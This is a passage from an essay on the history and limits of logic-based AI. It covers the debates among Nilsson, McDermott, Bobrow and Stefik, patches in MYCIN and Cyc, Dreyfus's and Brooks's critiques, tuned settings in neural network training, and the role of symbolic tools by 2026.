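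Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, defended metatheories by arguing that some advice about using knowledge is general, such as preferring the inference with the most general conclusion. He also denied that logicists relied only on deduction, citing circumscription and generalising from examples as useful but unsound forms of inference.

Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto thought McDermott had not gone far enough. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), they argued that logic's only advantage is that it makes soundness explicit, and that it does not propose or compare candidate plans. They also rejected the hope that builders could write separate bodies of knowledge about shapes, sizes and materials, combine them, and use deduction to work out whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring, because someone has to decide where each new piece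 of knowledge belongs. They proposed building programs from several search methods, each with its own place for specialised knowledge. They saw nothing wrong with programming, which they thought could have its own principles.

### Exceptions, cost and inconsistent numbers

Nilsson repeats McCarthy's example of a rule for starting a car, which fails if there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. Few people think of the potato until somebody mentions it. Nilsson answers that science has the same problem, because people use physical theories even though any of them may turn out to be wrong. The comparison is only partly fair, because a physicist can design an experiment to exclude unexpected conditions, while a delivery robot has to work in whatever conditions it meets.

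Exceptions and vagueness are a good explanation for why researchers added default rules, contexts and fuzzy truth values to logic. Theorem provers don't need these additions because they work from exact premises, but they still need search strategies and time limits, which exceptions and vagueness cannot explain.

The amount of computation that exact reasoning requires explains why search was limited and why faster computers have not removed the limits. If each new sentence doubles the work, as it can in Nilsson's probabilistic logic, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more sentences in the same time.

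But computing time does not explain the Yale shooting problem, which is small enough to solve by hand. Circumscription failed to predict Fred's death even with unlimited time. MYCIN's builders used certainty factors because they lacked the data for Bayes' theorem, not to save time. The formulas for certainty factors were no quicker to calculate than Bayes' theorem with findings treated as independent.

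People are also bad at supplying consistent probabilities. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who as a student had cared deeply about social justice. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. No assignment of probabilities to possible worlds can make the second more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

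This fits MYCIN and the numbers that Cyc's builders invented and then dropped. But Pathfinder's experts supplied thousands of probabilities by hand, and its belief network kept them coherent because each table covered a separate part of the model. So the structure that holds the numbers matters as much as people's skill at estimating them. Cyc's builders replaced their numbers with defaults, which were also additions to its logic.

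Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that knowledge from many sources is bound to be inconsistent. One model of a nuclear plant may imply that it is safe on a given day while another implies that it is not. Logic is powerful within each model but cannot settle the dispute between them. Hewitt thought that organisations settle such disputes by debate and negotiation, and that computer systems would have to take part. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, pointed out that under the logicists' own semantics, a knowledge base with one contradiction is as meaningless as gibberish, because no interpretation makes all of it true. He wanted a theory of meaning in which coherence comes in degrees. Hewitt's and Birnbaum's arguments give reason to expect additions like Cyc's microtheories.

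### Repairs that worked next week

A sponsor or customer can see whether a program gives a good answer, but not whether its numbers have a consistent meaning. Builders who must show results therefore have a reason to keep any repair that works. MYCIN's team never implemented Shortliffe's better-founded model, mainly because the program was already performing well. OpenCog's developers considered moving a known hack into their new system to save time.

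Pressure to demonstrate results explains why builders left some repairs unjustified better than it explains why they needed repairs at all. Reiter and McCarthy were theorists with no product to show when they invented their default logics, and those logics still needed repairs. By October 1987 Nilsson could list several responses to Hanks and McDermott, including two by Lifschitz and one by Yoav Shoham.

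Running programs had advantages too. Bobrow and Stefik argued that textbooks leave out much of what experts know, and that the way to find it is to let an expert work with a "stupid" program and see where it goes wrong. They saw writing everything down first, without testing it, as a retreat from the scientific method.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the symbols themselves were the problem. His 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, listed three kinds of information that he considered impossible to program. Facts are endless, so a program would never finish going through them. A person's needs are indeterminate until the situation makes them clear. Context is circular, because the parts of a situation get their meaning from the whole and the whole from its parts.

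The circle appears in a sentence like "the pen is too small for the pigs". A reader knows that *pen* means an enclosure because of the pigs, but in another sentence *pigs* might mean greedy people or blocks of iron. Cyc's contexts have the same difficulty, because a program that picks a context to find the relevant facts may need those facts to pick the context.

From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built robots that had no central store of statements. Layers of simple circuits linked their sensors to their motors. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. One of the robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from offices. Brooks thought a robot could usually look at the world instead of consulting a description of it.

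Nilsson granted that such machines act quickly, but warned that networks that do not reason "may sometimes perish in the act". He also thought that writing separate procedures for every situation would be too much work. Training has largely answered this second objection, since it can produce millions of specialised responses that nobody has to write.

The success of learned networks is the best evidence that hand-chosen symbols were the wrong units for perception and everyday language. Language models routinely choose the right sense of *pen*. Because they do so on digital computers, the obstacle Dreyfus described applied to facts that people write by hand, not to computers in general. Changing the units did not remove the fudge factors. Brooks's circuits, for example, included hand-set timers that controlled how long one signal blocked another.

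### Tuned settings in neural networks

A training program improves a neural network by making many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each change. In a simple case with a single weight w, the error is cw²/2, where c measures how sharply the error curves. Each step then replaces w with (1 − ηc)w. If c is 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves w each step and brings the error towards 0, while a rate of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5, so the error grows without limit. In this case, theory gives the exact boundary, 0.2. A large network has billions of weights and a curvature that changes during training, so engineers find a good rate mostly by trial.

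Many networks also use normalisation, which rescales their internal signals to a standard average and spread. When Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced a popular version in 2015, they said it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the other layers changed. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT made those inputs unstable after normalising them, and the networks still trained well. The original explanation was at best incomplete, but engineers kept using the method.

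Fudge factors also occur outside logic, as the history of a training method called Adam shows. Its inventors published a proof in 2014 that it would approach the best answer on a certain class of problems. Four years later, other researchers found a mistake in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails, but it remained one of the most widely used training methods.

Engineers can accept such settings because they measure the result on fresh data. Suppose that a network classifies n new examples, drawn independently from the same source as its future cases. The probability that its measured error rate differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

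2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 examples and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07%. The result holds for any network, however arbitrary its learning rate or normalisation.

The examples must be fresh. If an engineer tries 1,000 versions of a program that only guesses, on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the best version will probably get about 66 right. On 100 new questions, it will get about 50 right. Careful engineers therefore choose settings on one set of examples and measure the final error on another.

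Some symbolic systems had a measure of this kind. Engineers could see whether a fuzzy controller kept a machine running smoothly, and Richardson and Domingos tested their learned weights on data from a real department. Both approaches are among the clearer successes. Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and Goertzel's team noticed in 2026 that it still lacked the tests it needed. Chaudhri and colleagues credit a public library of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, with speeding up machine learning research, and want a similar resource for knowledge representation.

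Neural networks also had the advantage that a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the error, so a program can calculate which way to move billions of weights at once. Deleting one of Cyc's default rules may change an answer completely or not at all, so a program cannot calculate how to improve the rules in the same way. Builders of general systems also had no obvious error to measure. Language models partly avoided this problem because unseen text on any subject can test how well they predict the next word. However, a low prediction error is weak evidence that a model is honest or safe, which people want from a general system.

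### Patches that became theory

People may claim that logic always needs patches partly because of how they use the word "patch". Once someone justifies a patch, people treat it as part of the theory, and they still call only the failed ones patches.

McCarthy's 1986 draft describes a patch just before this happened. Blocks A, B and C are on a table. A program tries to put A on B and then B on C, but it cannot move a block that has something on top of it. The premises are:

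1. The first move succeeds unless something is abnormal about it.
2. If the first move succeeds, the second fails.
3. The second move succeeds unless something is abnormal about it.

People expect the first move to succeed and the second to fail. Circumscription also allows the first to fail for no reason, which lets the second succeed. Giving priority to the earlier move removes the unwanted case, and McCarthy was willing to accept this, perhaps as "a temporary expedient". He also saw that premise 2 works backwards as well as forwards, as in the Yale story, so the premises treat the two moves alike. Rules in the programming language Prolog already worked in only one direction, and two years later the definition behind answer set programming gave such rules an exact meaning.

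*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft from McCarthy's files, makes a broader version of this argument. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Once somebody works out the axioms, this intuition can also be deduced. Similarly, it became possible to deduce what a computer program does once its language had a formal semantics. Each such change took years of work on foundations, and according to the draft, common sense was likely to take years too.

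People can also overlook successful uses of pure logic that few now call AI. Database queries and the checks that compilers make on programs, for example, both rely on formal logic.

One way to reduce this bias is to list the additions to one system and trace what became of each. In MYCIN, the revised formula for combining evidence turned out to agree with Bayes' theorem under demanding assumptions. Heckerman eventually called the formula for chains a close approximation. The rule of taking the smallest factor matches fuzzy logic, but certainty factors are not degrees of truth. No one ever justified the cut-off at 0.2. Four cases from one program are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that later theory justifies some additions but not others. The selection effect also cannot explain away the original need, because even a patch that later became theory supplied something the first formalism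 lacked.

### Symbolic methods in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the strongest general AI systems were learned networks, which used symbolic programs mostly as tools. Proof checkers such as Lean are the most prominent example, and solvers are another. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories, which combines logic with arithmetic, can prove that a van cannot cover more than 100 kilometres in under an hour without exceeding 90 kilometres an hour.

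Symbolic systems also store knowledge, such as the relations between people, places and organisations in Google's knowledge graph. Chaudhri and colleagues note that such commercial graphs have mostly avoided everyday common sense, which Lenat most wanted to capture. They recommend curated knowledge where exact rules already exist and mistakes have serious consequences, as in calculating income tax. In September 2025 they gave another example, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, but about a year later AI models were settling mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They also cite a survey in which 61.8% of participants thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The survey measured opinion, and progress since then has come mainly from learned systems.

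Belle argues that critics underestimate logic because they identify it with classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Other logics have degrees of truth or probabilities, and the formulas in solvers can describe quantities that vary continuously. Belle adds that supporters of the symbolic approach never explicitly claimed that the brain contains such symbols. Engineers built aeroplanes from the principles of aerodynamics without copying feathers, and a theory of good reasoning might likewise be useful without copying the brain. To test a network for a skill like deduction, researchers must first define that skill.

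Belle is right that logic can handle both uncertainty and continuous quantities. But the word "logic" then covers a great deal. Birnbaum observed that in a broad enough sense, any scheme for representing knowledge and reasoning with it is a logic, even a neural network. A success for logic in that sense would be little evidence for the original plan to write down common sense and deduce what to do.

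*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), another unsigned draft from McCarthy's files, said that only a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise could beat the logicists. It predicted that anyone who tried to express general common sense in a form that others could use would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models have largely proved that prediction wrong. They express common sense in ordinary English, which Nilsson had considered too ambiguous for computers. But when mathematicians want a proof that a machine can check line by line, the same models write it in a formal logic.
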